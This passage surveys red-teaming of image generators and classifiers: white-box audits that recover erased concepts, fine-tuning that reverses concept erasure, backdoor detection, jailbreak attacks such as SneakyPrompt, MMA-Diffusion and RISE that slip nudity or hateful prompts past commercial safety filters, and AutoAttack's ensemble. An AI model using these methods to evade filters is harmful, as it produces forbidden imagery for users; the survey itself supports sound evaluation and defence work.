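Most of the attacks described so far change the model's input, such as the prompt, an embedding, a picture or the starting noise. A tester with access to the weights can also change the weights or the activations, which are the numbers passed between the model's layers as it runs. Black-box attacks cannot find any failures that appear only under these tests.

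### The case for more than black-box access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testers can prove that a failure exists by finding an input that causes it, but can't show that there are no others, because a model accepts far too many inputs to try them all. A developer who knows which inputs an auditor will use can also correct the outputs for those inputs and leave the underlying flaw in place.

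One example is a chatbot that panders to its user's politics. A black-box tester can collect conversations in which the chatbot doesn't pander, but it might still pander in the next one. A white-box tester can train a classifier on the chatbot's activations to predict whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can predict this, the chatbot probably lacks the information it would need to pander.

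Casper and colleagues also recommend attacking the activations directly, because some concepts may be easier to reach there than through the input. They recommend fine-tuning the model to see whether a harmful ability that earlier training had hidden comes back. An auditor could run all these tests on the developer's servers without copying the weights.

They concede that some black-box attacks are competitive, especially on language models, but expect white-box attacks to find different failures. As an example, they cite gradient attacks, which produce unintelligible prompts that a person would be unlikely to think of. However, Ring-A-Bell finds such prompts without gradients.

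*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that black-box results reflect how the system would behave in practice. Tests that alter activations lack this advantage because ordinary users can't make such changes.

### How SAE-Audit works

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, tested whether changing some activations would bring back an erased concept while the prompt, weights and starting noise stayed the same. Their method, SAE-Audit, requires the model's weights from both before and after erasure.

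Activations are hard to interpret directly because each number usually helps to represent many things. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here h is the list of activations at one position in the unfinished picture, b is a constant, each d is a learned direction, and each z measures how strongly that direction is present. Researchers call the directions features and hope that each corresponds to something recognizable, such as fur. In SAE-Audit, at most 32 of the z values can be nonzero, out of 5,120 in the widest layers. Shi and colleagues trained the autoencoders only on the original model's activations, then used them to describe both models' activations with the same features.

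They identified the features that matter for a concept using pairs of prompts that differed in little else, such as a cat on a city sidewalk and a dog on the same sidewalk. Each concept had 20 pairs spread over five kinds of scene, with ten random seeds per pair. They used three kinds of scene to choose the features, one to set the strength of the change and one for the final test. They kept only cases in which the original model drew the concept and the erased model did not. This excluded the 21% of all cases in which the erased model still drew the concept from the plain prompt.

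For each feature, let μ be the average difference in z between the two prompts in the original model, s the standard deviation of that difference, and μ′ the average difference in the erased model. The feature's score is

V = (|μ| / s) · (1 − R), where R = μ′/μ, limited to between 0 and 1

Suppose μ = 2 and s = 0.5. If erasure reduces the difference to μ′ = 0.2, the score is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. If the difference stays at 1.8, the score is 0.4. The score is therefore higher for features that responded reliably to the concept before erasure and respond much less afterwards.

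SAE-Audit takes the ten best features at each of three places in the denoiser and combines them into a fixed direction for each place, v = μ₁d₁ + … + μ₁₀d₁₀. While the erased model generates a picture, SAE-Audit replaces h with

h + α · v

at every position and every denoising step, after rescaling v to the units of h. The strength, α, stays the same for all test prompts. As a control, Shi and colleagues assigned the same μ values to randomly chosen features and added the resulting direction at the same α.

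### What came back

Shi and colleagues tested six erasure methods and 13 concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough usable cases. They ran each audit twice, with different rules for choosing the three places. Rule 1 compares the concept's effect on the activations with how much that effect varies, and rule 2 compares it with the size of the activations without the concept. These are some of the success rates for ESD-x, as judged by automatic detectors:

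| Concept | SAE-Audit, rule 1 | Random direction | SAE-Audit, rule 2 | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Bicycle | 0.18 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Truck | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Nudity | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Stormtrooper | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Pikachu | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Seurat's style | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Monet's style | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

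A concept counted as recovered if SAE-Audit beat the random direction by at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test. Rule 1 recovered the concept in 22 of the 67 combinations, rule 2 in 37, and at least one of the two in 40. Objects and nudity made up 28 of the combinations tested and 26 of the 40 recoveries. Monet's style was never recovered, and Pikachu was recovered under only one erasure method.

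The headline figures, such as 0.74 for cats and 1.00 for bicycles, use whichever rule did better on the test cases, so they overstate what a tester should expect. Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory and ran a new test on cats erased with UCE, fixing the whole procedure in advance. The detector found cats in 7 of 48 pictures with SAE-Audit and in none with the random direction. The rate in the first test was 76%, but that test excluded scenes in which the original model drew no cat. In the new test, the original model drew a cat in 21 of the 48 cases, so SAE-Audit restored roughly a third of the cats that could be restored.

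People who judged a sample of the cat pictures also recognized a cat in 12 of 20 made with SAE-Audit's direction and 2 of 20 made with the random one. The rest of the scene matched the prompt in 10 of those 12 and 1 of those 2. A trial on the newer generator FLUX.1-schnell was less convincing, with 11 successes in 48 for SAE-Audit, 8 for the random direction and 6 for no change.

### Texture, and a direction that carries the concept

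The detectors sometimes responded to texture. Every bicycle test prompt included a person, and a detector found a person in 99% to 100% of the pictures before the change. With rule 2, repeated bicycle frames filled the pictures, and only 1% still showed a person. Seurat painted in small dots, so Shi and colleagues added "a pointillist painting" to the classifier's options. SAE-Audit's success rate on ESD-x fell from 0.94 to 0.19, while the original model's fell only from 0.88 to 0.75. Most of the pictures counted as recovered Seurats were therefore only generic pointillist images.

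The added direction also comes from the original model, so it may supply part of the concept. In an early version of the experiment, Shi and colleagues added the cat direction while prompting for a dog. A detector found cats in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 3 for a random direction. As with the inverted noise that seemed to store a whole picture, it is hard to separate what the test adds from what the model retains. Copying is less of a concern here because the same direction is added at every position, so it can't store a layout. The erased model still has to turn it into a cat with a head and legs in the right places.

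That ability is not very surprising, because five of the six erasure methods change only cross-attention layers. Most of the denoiser is therefore identical to the original and can probably still use the original's signal for "cat". The sixth method, ESD-u, changes the other layers instead, and SAE-Audit recovered fewer concepts from it, none with rule 1 and five of 13 with rule 2.

Failing to recover a concept is weak evidence that the model has lost it. Directions built from selected features did not recover Monet's style, but it came back when Shi and colleagues added the average difference between all the activations for the paired prompts, without an autoencoder. This had a success rate of 88% against ESD-u. The original model's own Monets passed the same detector only 47% of the time, so the detector was probably responding to exaggerated brushwork. The recovered pictures did have Monet's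 brushwork, but not his composition.

SAE-Audit's choice of features could also be improved. SAeUron, an erasure method based on sparse autoencoders, has a different rule for finding a concept's features. On the 48 new cat cases, features chosen by that rule succeeded 21 times, compared with 8 for SAE-Audit's features.

### Attacks on inputs usually recovered more

Shi and colleagues ran several other recovery methods on the same erased models. The last column gives the average over all 67 combinations, where available:

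| Method | Cat, ESD-x | Cat, UCE | Nudity, ESD-x | Van Gogh, ESD-x | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-Audit, rule 1 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| SAE-Audit, rule 2 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Textual Inversion | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Noise probe, best of 24 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Fine-tuning guided by the original model | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 1.00 | – |

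SAE-Audit found failures that particular attacks missed. On cats erased with UCE, SAE-Audit succeeded and UnlearnDiffAtk failed in at least 31% of cases. SAE-Audit succeeded and the noise probe failed in at least 60%, whichever rule was used for that comparison. But Textual Inversion did better than SAE-Audit on those cats, so SAE-Audit may not have found anything that all the input attacks missed. The best candidate for such a failure is Monet's style, which neither Textual Inversion nor UnlearnDiffAtk brought back, but the only successful direction mainly restored brushwork.

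The comparison is somewhat uneven. Textual Inversion learned from 25 pictures of the concept, and UnlearnDiffAtk optimized each prompt separately, while SAE-Audit used one fixed change. But SAE-Audit needs the original model's activations, which Textual Inversion does not. The noise probe averaged only 0.04 with a single picture per case, so most of its 0.39 came from trying 24 settings and keeping the best result.

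None of these competing methods is a black-box attack, so the experiment can't show directly what black-box tests miss. Running BEAP on the same 67 combinations would show this directly.

### Is an altered activation an attack?

Whether a failure of this kind is a security weakness depends on who could exploit it. Users of a hosted service can't access the model's activations. Someone who has downloaded the erased model can, but they need the original model to build the direction, and anyone who has the original can already prompt it for a cat. The main exception is an insider who builds the direction and passes it to people who have only the erased model.

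SAE-Audit's results are therefore mostly evidence about what the weights retain. They count against the claim that the model has lost the ability to draw cats, but not against the weaker claim that users can't get it to draw them. To show a practical weakness, a tester would have to find a prompt or picture that produces similar activations.

### Bringing concepts back by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is more realistic as a threat, because people who download a model often train it further. *Erased or Dormant?* tests two ways of reversing ESD and UCE. The first turns ESD's own training around. It trains the model to match

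ε(z, c*, t) + γ · [ε(z, c, t) − ε(z, ∅, t)]

where c is the erased concept, such as a church, and c* a broader one, such as a building. This target leads back towards the erased concept. The second method, DreamBooth, trains the model on a few pictures of the concept together with a rare word.

For ten objects erased with ESD, a classifier recognized the object in 0.48% of pictures before fine-tuning, 76.68% after the reversed training and 46.98% after DreamBooth. The rate was 74.88% for the unedited model. For UCE, the rate rose from 11.24% to 48.80% after the reversed training and 58.25% after DreamBooth. When the erased object was a cassette player, each method took less than seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

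These tests can't show how much of a concept the model had retained, because fine-tuning can also teach the concept again. DreamBooth does this by training the model on example pictures. After DreamBooth training, the ESD model's similarity score for Caravaggio's style was 0.971, compared with 0.226 for the unedited model, so the pictures had clearly added something. The paper is also unclear about whether the reversed training takes its target from the erased model or the original. The original would provide knowledge that the erased model might lack.

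A better control is to train on pictures that don't show the concept. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, erased cars, ships and birds from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned it on other objects. They also erased 100 celebrities and fine-tuned on different ones. These are some of the rates at which the erased concepts appeared:

| Erasure method | Objects, before | Objects, after | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after |
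|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 19.2% | 99.0% | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.2% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| MACE | 4.5% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| UCE | 2.3% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The new pictures didn't show the 100 celebrities, so the ESD model must have retained most of its knowledge of what they look like. This failure also matters in practice because a user could trigger it by accident. Some fine-tuned models even drew an erased object when the prompt named something else, such as a car instead of an airplane. No amount of testing inputs on the released model would reveal what happens after further training, which supports Casper and colleagues' case for fine-tuning in audits.

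UCE's results hardly changed, but that doesn't mean the concepts were gone. UCE would rank far above ESD if the methods were judged by fine-tuning on unrelated pictures, but it ranked below both versions of ESD in Lu and colleagues' Textual Inversion experiment.

*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) measures how many training pictures it takes to bring back an erased concept. Golf balls erased with ESD-u returned after fine-tuning on 50 pictures, and ESD-x was about four times as resistant. The paper's explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning updates the same weights that ESD-u changed. As with inverted noise, these counts need to be compared with those for a model that never learned the concept.

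### Detecting backdoors from outputs alone

Casper and colleagues list backdoors among the failures that black-box tests don't reliably detect. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and later sets off with a trigger, such as an unusual word in the prompt. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless detected many triggered prompts using only the generated images.

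BlackMirror has a vision-language model list the objects in a picture and compares them with those in the prompt. If the prompt asks for a dog and the picture shows a cat, it treats both objects as suspicious. An ordinary mistake could explain the mismatch, so BlackMirror removes correctly drawn objects from the prompt, generates five new pictures and checks whether the mismatch persists. A planted behaviour should persist because the trigger is still in the prompt. Without this second step, BlackMirror raised false alarms on 93% of harmless prompts. It runs similar checks for unexpected styles and inserted patches.

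Li and colleagues tested eight backdoor settings on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with triggers in half of the prompts. F1 combines the share of triggered prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct:

| Detector | What it examines | Triggered prompts caught | False alarms on harmless prompts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackMirror | Pictures | 95.4% | 15.1% | 89.5 |
| UFID | Pictures | 79.6% | 48.8% | 72.3 |
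| NaviT2I | Activations | 84.8% | 9.3% | 87.1 |
| T2IShield | Attention maps | 43.2% | 45.3% | 47.3 |

A fourth rival, GrainPS, also uses attention maps but has results for only four settings. On those four, its average F1 was 91.3, compared with 90.4 for BlackMirror. By this measure, BlackMirror was about as good as the best white-box detectors, although NaviT2I and GrainPS raised fewer false alarms.

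False alarms would matter more in practice, where triggers are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 contained a trigger, BlackMirror would raise about 151 false alarms for each triggered prompt and NaviT2I about 93, too many for either to block prompts automatically.

BlackMirror also checks prompts that someone else supplies. In the experiment, half of these prompts already contained the trigger, so the results show that a tester can often recognize a backdoor from its effects once a prompt has activated it. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would first have to find it, and Li and colleagues did not test that.

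## Testing a complete image service with its filters

A commercial image service adds a prompt filter and an image checker to its generator, and may also rewrite prompts. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) describes these stages as a sequence in which each can reject the request. A forbidden picture reaches the user only if every stage fails to block the request.

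An attack on the generator's weights ignores the service's filters and prompt rewriter, so its success rate can overstate the weakness of the whole service. The rate can also understate that weakness, for instance if the rewriter makes a vague request more explicit. Computing gradients through the whole service is difficult because a filter may return only a yes or no and the rewriter returns words. An outsider usually doesn't know which components the service has.

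In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested one generator with and without the service around it. They sent 5,940 image-editing requests to a Qwen model on their own computers and to Alibaba's commercial version of it. Their own copy blocked nothing. The service blocked 11.8% of requests with an unsafe image and 1.7% of those with a safe one. It blocked 61.9% of requests with an unsafe sexual image. The service returned only an error code for blocked requests, so the researchers couldn't tell what had stopped them.

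### Two early attacks on filtered services

*SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced an automated attack that learns from queries through reinforcement learning. It rewards a prompt for passing the filter and for producing a picture close to the original request. The attack measures closeness with a text encoder that runs on the attacker's computer and may differ from the service's encoder. It produced forbidden pictures with DALL·E 2, OpenAI's generator at the time.

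In *MMA-Diffusion*, Yang, Gao and colleagues instead used gradients from an open model's text encoder to find prompts with nearly the same embedding as a forbidden request, then tried those prompts on other generators. They sent 300 such prompts to the image service Midjourney, ten for each of 30 requests. About 32% of the prompts produced a forbidden picture, but for 83% of the requests, at least one of the ten prompts did.

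Success also varied by subject. For adult content, 22% of prompts passed Midjourney's filter, and 18% of those produced a forbidden picture, so the overall success rate was about 4%.

### Why failure rates can't simply be multiplied

That multiplication is correct because the 18% counts only prompts that had already passed the filter. A tester who measures the generator and the filter separately doesn't have this figure. Suppose that 100 adversarial prompts produce 40 forbidden pictures when the filter is off, and that the filter lets 50 of the same prompts through. Multiplying the two rates gives 20%. But half of the prompts might be explicit, which helps the generator and alerts the filter, while the other half are vague:

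| Prompts | Number | Generator fails | Filter lets through | Expected to do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 50 | 36 | 5 | 3.6 |
| Vague | 50 | 4 | 45 | 3.6 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 50 | 7.2 |

Here the service fails on about 7% of prompts, roughly a third of the predicted 20%. The prediction could also be too low. If the filter let through all 40 prompts that work on the generator, the service would fail on 40%. The two separate rates are consistent with any failure rate from 0% to 40%.

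With an image checker as well, the correct calculation is

P(service fails) = P(prompt passes) · P(picture is forbidden | prompt passes) · P(checker misses it | both)

Attacks push these probabilities towards the dangerous end because they search for prompts on which all the stages fail together. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, explain why such prompts exist. A filter judges whether a text is safe, while a generator extracts what to draw, and the two often use different text encoders. A change in wording can therefore affect one much more than the other. Their attack exploits this difference without querying the target. Its average success rate across six combinations of filter and generator was 29% or 33%, depending on the detector.

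### Five attacks behind the same filters

*JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, 2025) compared five attacks on seven generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the newer FLUX.1-dev. It used 400 harmful requests, 50 from each of eight categories. Human annotators had checked the requests, which matters because the same annotators judged 36% of the prompts in I2P, a popular collection of supposedly harmful prompts, to be harmless or irrelevant.

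The language model GPT-4o-mini filtered the prompts, and a classifier called Multihead Detector checked the pictures. GPT-4o then judged whether the pictures that got through were harmful, and people verified its positive verdicts. Averaged over the seven generators, the results were:

| Attack | What guides the choice of words | Passed both filters | Confirmed harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | Responses to queries and a local text encoder | 7.7% | 7.5% |
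| DACA | A language model that rewrites parts of the request | 55.7% | 6.1% |
| MMA-Diffusion | Gradients of a text encoder | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| PGJ | A language model that substitutes words | 50.9% | 3.5% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Distance in a text encoder | 0.6% | 0.3% |

DACA and PGJ passed the filters far more often than the other attacks, but around nine in ten of their pictures that got through were not confirmed as harmful. Rewriting the prompts had probably removed much of what made the requests harmful. Measuring only how often prompts pass the filters would make these two attacks look many times more dangerous than SneakyPrompt, which had the highest rate of pictures confirmed as harmful.

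The figures for the other three attacks are odd because GPT-4o judged every picture that passed the filters to be harmful, on all seven generators. Perhaps Jin and colleagues counted a prompt as passing only if its picture was harmful, in which case the third column doesn't measure the same thing for every attack. They also say a successful attack's picture must match the original request, but the formula in the supplement to *JailbreakDiffBench* leaves this condition out. Including it would probably lower the success rates.

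Jin and colleagues report no run with the filters off, so their experiment doesn't directly show how much the filters helped. The original MMA-Diffusion results give a rough idea. With only a word list to filter prompts and no image checker, 75% of attempts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced a picture that the multi-headed detector flagged, which Yang, Gao and colleagues counted as a success. Jin and colleagues used a detector from the same earlier study as their image checker, so a flagged picture counted as a failed attack. With GPT-4o-mini also screening the prompts, MMA-Diffusion's confirmed success rate on the same generator was 4.75%. The two experiments used different requests, but using a detector as a defence instead of as the judge can turn a successful attack into a failed one.

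These filters were not especially strict. In separate tests, GPT-4o-mini caught 84% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 14% of harmless ones. Multihead Detector caught 54% of harmful pictures, compared with 86% for GPT-4o. But stricter filtering can make a service hard to use. As a prompt filter, GPT-4o caught 91% of harmful prompts but also flagged 55% of harmless ones.

Jin and colleagues classify MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell as white-box because both use a text encoder's weights, but neither attack uses the filters' weights. Their low scores therefore show that an attack built for the generator can fail against the service. They don't show that a gradient attack on the whole service would fail. Jin and colleagues attribute Ring-A-Bell's low score to its random-looking words, which a language model easily detects.

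### Older attacks on current services

In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether older attacks still work on commercial services. They reproduced SneakyPrompt, PGJ and a newer attack, MACPrompt, in their original settings and came within a few points of the published results. On DALL·E 3, none of the three produced a picture that people confirmed as a violation.

Another of their experiments isolates the effect of moderation. They trained two prompt-writing attacks against a FLUX.2 generator with a lenient image filter, and 8.3% and 13.0% of the pictures counted as violations. When they kept the generator but lowered the score at which the filter blocks a picture, both rates fell to zero. Training against the strict filter from the start also gave 0%, because the attacks had almost no successful attempts to learn from. A query attack can therefore lose its signal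 much as the gradient attacks on the ballot classifiers did.

Kharlapenko and colleagues also found that earlier papers had relied on poor judges. NudeNet, a common nudity detector, recognized only 8% of the DALL·E 3 pictures that people had labelled explicit. One likely reason is that the service's own checker had already removed the easily detected ones. Other judges raised too many false alarms, and so did NudeNet in one run of RPG-RT, an attack that trains a language model to write prompts. NudeNet counted successes for 17 of 33 prompts, but a judge calibrated against human labels accepted only 3 of the 990 pictures, so at most 3 prompts had worked.

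Kharlapenko and colleagues' own attack, RISE, is black-box. A language model develops general strategies for writing prompts, keeps those that lead to the highest-scoring pictures, and combines what it learns from them. After a search of 2,500 pictures, they used the best strategies to write new prompts and generated three pictures from each. People confirmed nudity for 13.3% of prompts on DALL·E 3, 9.5% on Google's Nano Banana 2 and 3.3% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Based on the calibrated judge alone, the DALL·E 3 figure would have been 24.4%.

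A low rate for one kind of content doesn't mean a service is robust in general. On GPT-Image-2, the estimated rate for hateful pictures was 31%, although people agreed less about what counted as hateful. Kharlapenko and colleagues compared RISE with other query and transfer attacks. They didn't compare it with a gradient attack on the services, which would have required the companies' model weights.

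### Harmful pictures from ordinary wording

Prompt filters have difficulty catching harmful requests when the prompt looks harmless. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, searched for such prompts with AdvPIE, a black-box attack. A language model revises initially harmless prompts over 20 rounds, using scores for both the text and the pictures. An attempt succeeds if the prompt passes moderation and at least one of three pictures is harmful.

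On the commercial Stable Diffusion API, AdvPIE's success rate was 50% when judged by the model Gemma, 38% by LLaVA Guard and 1% by Google's SafeSearch. SafeSearch covers fewer kinds of harm, which explains part of the gap. Gemma also guided the search, so its figure may be too high. On four open models, at least two of three human judges confirmed success in 11% to 15% of sampled attempts, and all three did so in only 1.5% to 3%. Ma and colleagues report no human check for the commercial API.

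They also found that an older attack, ART, succeeded 40% of the time on that API, again with Gemma as the judge. Kharlapenko and colleagues got no confirmed violations from ART on their strictly filtered test system. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the systems, judges and kinds of harm were all different. But they show that the claim "older attacks still work" is only meaningful for a particular service and judge.

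AdvPIE's prompts look ordinary, but they come from a search, so its success rates don't show how often a user would cause such a failure by accident. Yang, Wu and colleagues' editing requests come closer, because they used nine fixed instructions and no search. Some of the instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness, while others asked for something harmful:

| Share of requests blocked | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | OpenAI's GPT-Image-1-mini |
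|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction, any image | 87.1% | 81.6% |
| Neutral instruction, unsafe image | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Harmless or protective edit | 14.0% | 11.5% |

When the instruction was harmful, both services blocked requests about as often with a safe image as with an unsafe one. They therefore seem to rely mainly on the text, as AdvUnlearn's training does. Sexual images were an exception, because both services blocked requests much more often when the image was unsafe, so filters can take the image into account.

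It is debatable whether brightening a violent photograph counts as a failure. Yang, Wu and colleagues recorded only whether the service returned a picture, not whether the edit did any harm. The last row of the table shows the opposite failure, where the services refused reasonable requests, including some to blur or hide unsafe content. An attack on the generator alone would not reveal these refusals either.

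### What outsiders and developers can test

An outsider measures the behaviour that users encounter. The result includes any correlation between the stages, so the outsider doesn't need to multiply their separate success rates. But an outsider can rarely tell from a refusal whether the prompt filter, the generator or the image checker was responsible. An outsider also can't tell whether the generator is safe or is only protected by a strict filter, which the company may change at any time.

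A developer can let every request run to the end and record what each stage would have decided, which gives real counts for a table like the one above for 100 prompts. The developer can also attack each stage with gradients, using the score behind a filter's yes-or-no decision. That score can show whether an attack is getting closer to succeeding even when every attempt is blocked, information that the strict FLUX.2 experiment lacked.

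Yang, Gao and colleagues show how much access to a filter's weights can help an attacker. They altered photographs using gradients computed through both Stable Diffusion and its image checker, then asked the model to edit the photographs in a forbidden way. With up to four tries, 89% of the edits got past that checker, but only 31% and 20% got past two other checkers whose gradients they hadn't used. Those two may also have been stricter, because Yang, Gao and colleagues don't report how many edits of unaltered photographs each would have blocked.

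An attack that succeeds against one stage can still fail at another. To learn which attacks a user could reproduce, the developer therefore has to run the ones it finds through the complete service and also search that service with queries.

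## Combining both kinds of attack in one evaluation

Testers of image classifiers already have a standard tool that runs both white-box and black-box attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, which tries three gradient attacks and one black-box attack on every image. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public benchmark for robust classifiers.

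### Four attacks on every image

Two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with large steps and halve them when progress slows. One version uses the usual loss. The other uses a loss designed to avoid zero gradients like those of the ballot classifiers:

L = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the classifier's raw score for the right label, and z₁ and z₃ are its highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves L unchanged, so extreme confidence alone can't make the gradient vanish. The remaining gradient attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the label. Square Attack, the black-box attack in the set, can make up to 5,000 queries per image.

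AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks:

robust accuracy = average over images of [minimum over attacks of correct(image, attack)]

where "correct" is 1 or 0. Reporting only the strongest attack's result would hide any failures that only the weaker attacks found.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers without random components. It measured a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of them, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13. Combining the four attacks' results lowered the measured accuracy by at most 2.2 points compared with the best single attack on each classifier. But the best attack varied, and each of the four did badly on some classifier. PGD with the new loss was at most 12 points behind the best attack, while Square Attack was up to 71 points behind. The main benefit of AutoAttack is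 therefore that the evaluation still works when one attack fails.

### How Square Attack searches

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe a random search that doesn't even estimate a gradient. It tries to lower the margin of the right label over the best wrong one:

1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers the colour values by ε at random.
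2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, set the whole square to either ε above or ε below the original image.
3. Query the classifier. Keep the change if the margin fell, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat with smaller squares as the search goes on, until the label is wrong or the queries run out.

If the first squares cover 5% of a 224 × 224 picture, they shrink from 50 pixels wide to 3 over 10,000 queries.

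Squares work well because many classifiers use filters that process small square windows. A 6 × 6 square contains 16 different 3 × 3 windows, while a 3 × 12 strip of the same area contains 10. On one ordinary classifier, successful attacks averaged 73 queries with single-coloured squares and 401 when the search changed the same number of scattered pixels independently.

The search compares scores at points that differ by up to 2ε in each pixel value, so it can still work when gradients are masked close to the image.

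### Where Square Attack found more

In Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack beat every gradient attack on eight of nine classifiers of handwritten digits, by between 0.6 and 5.6 points. On the ninth, it tied with a gradient attack at 0% accuracy. Among the 28 CIFAR-10 classifiers tested with a limit on each pixel, it did best on only one:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28% |
| PGD, usual loss | 39.99% |
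| PGD, new loss | 32.34% |
| FAB | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| All four, scored per image | 18.50% |

Square Attack succeeded where the best gradient attack failed on at least 11.9% of images. The share on which Square Attack succeeded and all three gradient attacks failed could be from zero to 13.84%, because the table doesn't show how much the gradient attacks' successes overlap. At least one gradient attack succeeded where Square Attack failed on 1.94% of images.

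Andriushchenko and colleagues report a wider gap for a digit classifier trained to resist small changes to each pixel but attacked under a limit on the total size of the change. At one limit, accuracy was 69.2% after PGD from a single start, 36.0% after PGD with 100 random starts, and 2.4% after Square Attack. Accuracy after three other black-box attacks was 32.4%, 75.8% and 94.9%, so black-box access alone doesn't explain Square Attack's result.

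### What AutoAttack misses

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences and concluded that nobody can automate the work of adapting an attack to a defence. The later Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence kept 47.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, but only 13.6% under the adapted attacks of Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues.

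Both halves of AutoAttack can fail on the same model. Boytsov and colleagues put their denoising front end before classifiers that already had some adversarial training. They then attacked copies without the front end and transferred the images:

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | No attack | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | With Square Attack added | Transfer from copies without the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
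| One classifier | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Random choice of three | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

Square Attack exposed the single classifier's weakness but found almost nothing when the system chose at random among three classifiers. AutoAttack's version for random defences leaves out Square Attack, so Boytsov and colleagues had to add it.

AutoAttack also struggles with defences that use a diffusion model to clean up each image before classification. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that ordinary PGD, with gradients averaged over the defence's randomness, generally succeeded more often than AutoAttack. *ADBM* (2024) suggests that the randomness may interfere with AutoAttack's automatic choice of step size. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) points to a different problem, which is that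 AutoAttack's standard version looks for an image that the classifier gets wrong once. An attack on a random defence needs an image that the classifier usually gets wrong.

The choice of attack can reverse the ranking of defences. In *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024), the clean-up defences looked better than adversarial training under AutoAttack but worse under averaged PGD.

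### Using black-box finds to repair the white-box attack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends at least one gradient-free attack and one attack that sees only the predicted label. The gradient-free attacks are mainly a check for gradient masking, on individual images as well as on average. When a black-box attack succeeds on images where the white-box attack failed, the tester should check whether those images have something in common and find out why the white-box attack missed them.

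Testers can therefore use the failures that only the black-box attack finds to improve the white-box attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest several ways to start. One is to double the number of steps, which should make no difference if the attack has already converged. Another is to try many thousands of random changes to the input. If these find a failure that the attack missed, the attack can be improved. If the defence uses randomness, the tester can fix the randomness, get the attack working and then gradually bring the randomness back. Carlini and colleagues also warn that random defences often defeat gradient-free attacks, and that adding several nearly identical attacks is not useful.

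### What carries over to image generators

Per-case scoring carries over easily to generators, and Chin and colleagues already used it to combine their two versions of P4D. Running different attacks with standard settings and then adapting them to the model also makes sense. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a case and what counts as a success. *Position* (2025), a paper about attacks on language models, argues that the field now studies problems that are less clearly defined and harder to evaluate than attacks on classifiers.

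Most classifiers always give the same answer to the same image, but a generator may draw an erased object from one starting noise and not from another. The tester therefore has to decide in advance how many pictures to generate and how many must show the object for the attack to count as a success. For randomized classifiers, Croce and Hein ran each attack five times and used the attack with the best average on each image. A tester of generators could do the same, but should then generate new pictures from the selected input, because the attack may have scored best by chance.

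Scoring each case by its worst result also makes a false alarm more likely, because the detector checks several outputs, as it does with repeated tries. After a bug let their attack change images more than allowed, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues saved the attacked images and checked them with a separate program. A similar check for generators is to save the inputs that produced the worst results, generate new pictures from them, and have the pictures judged by people or by a detector that guided none of the attacks.

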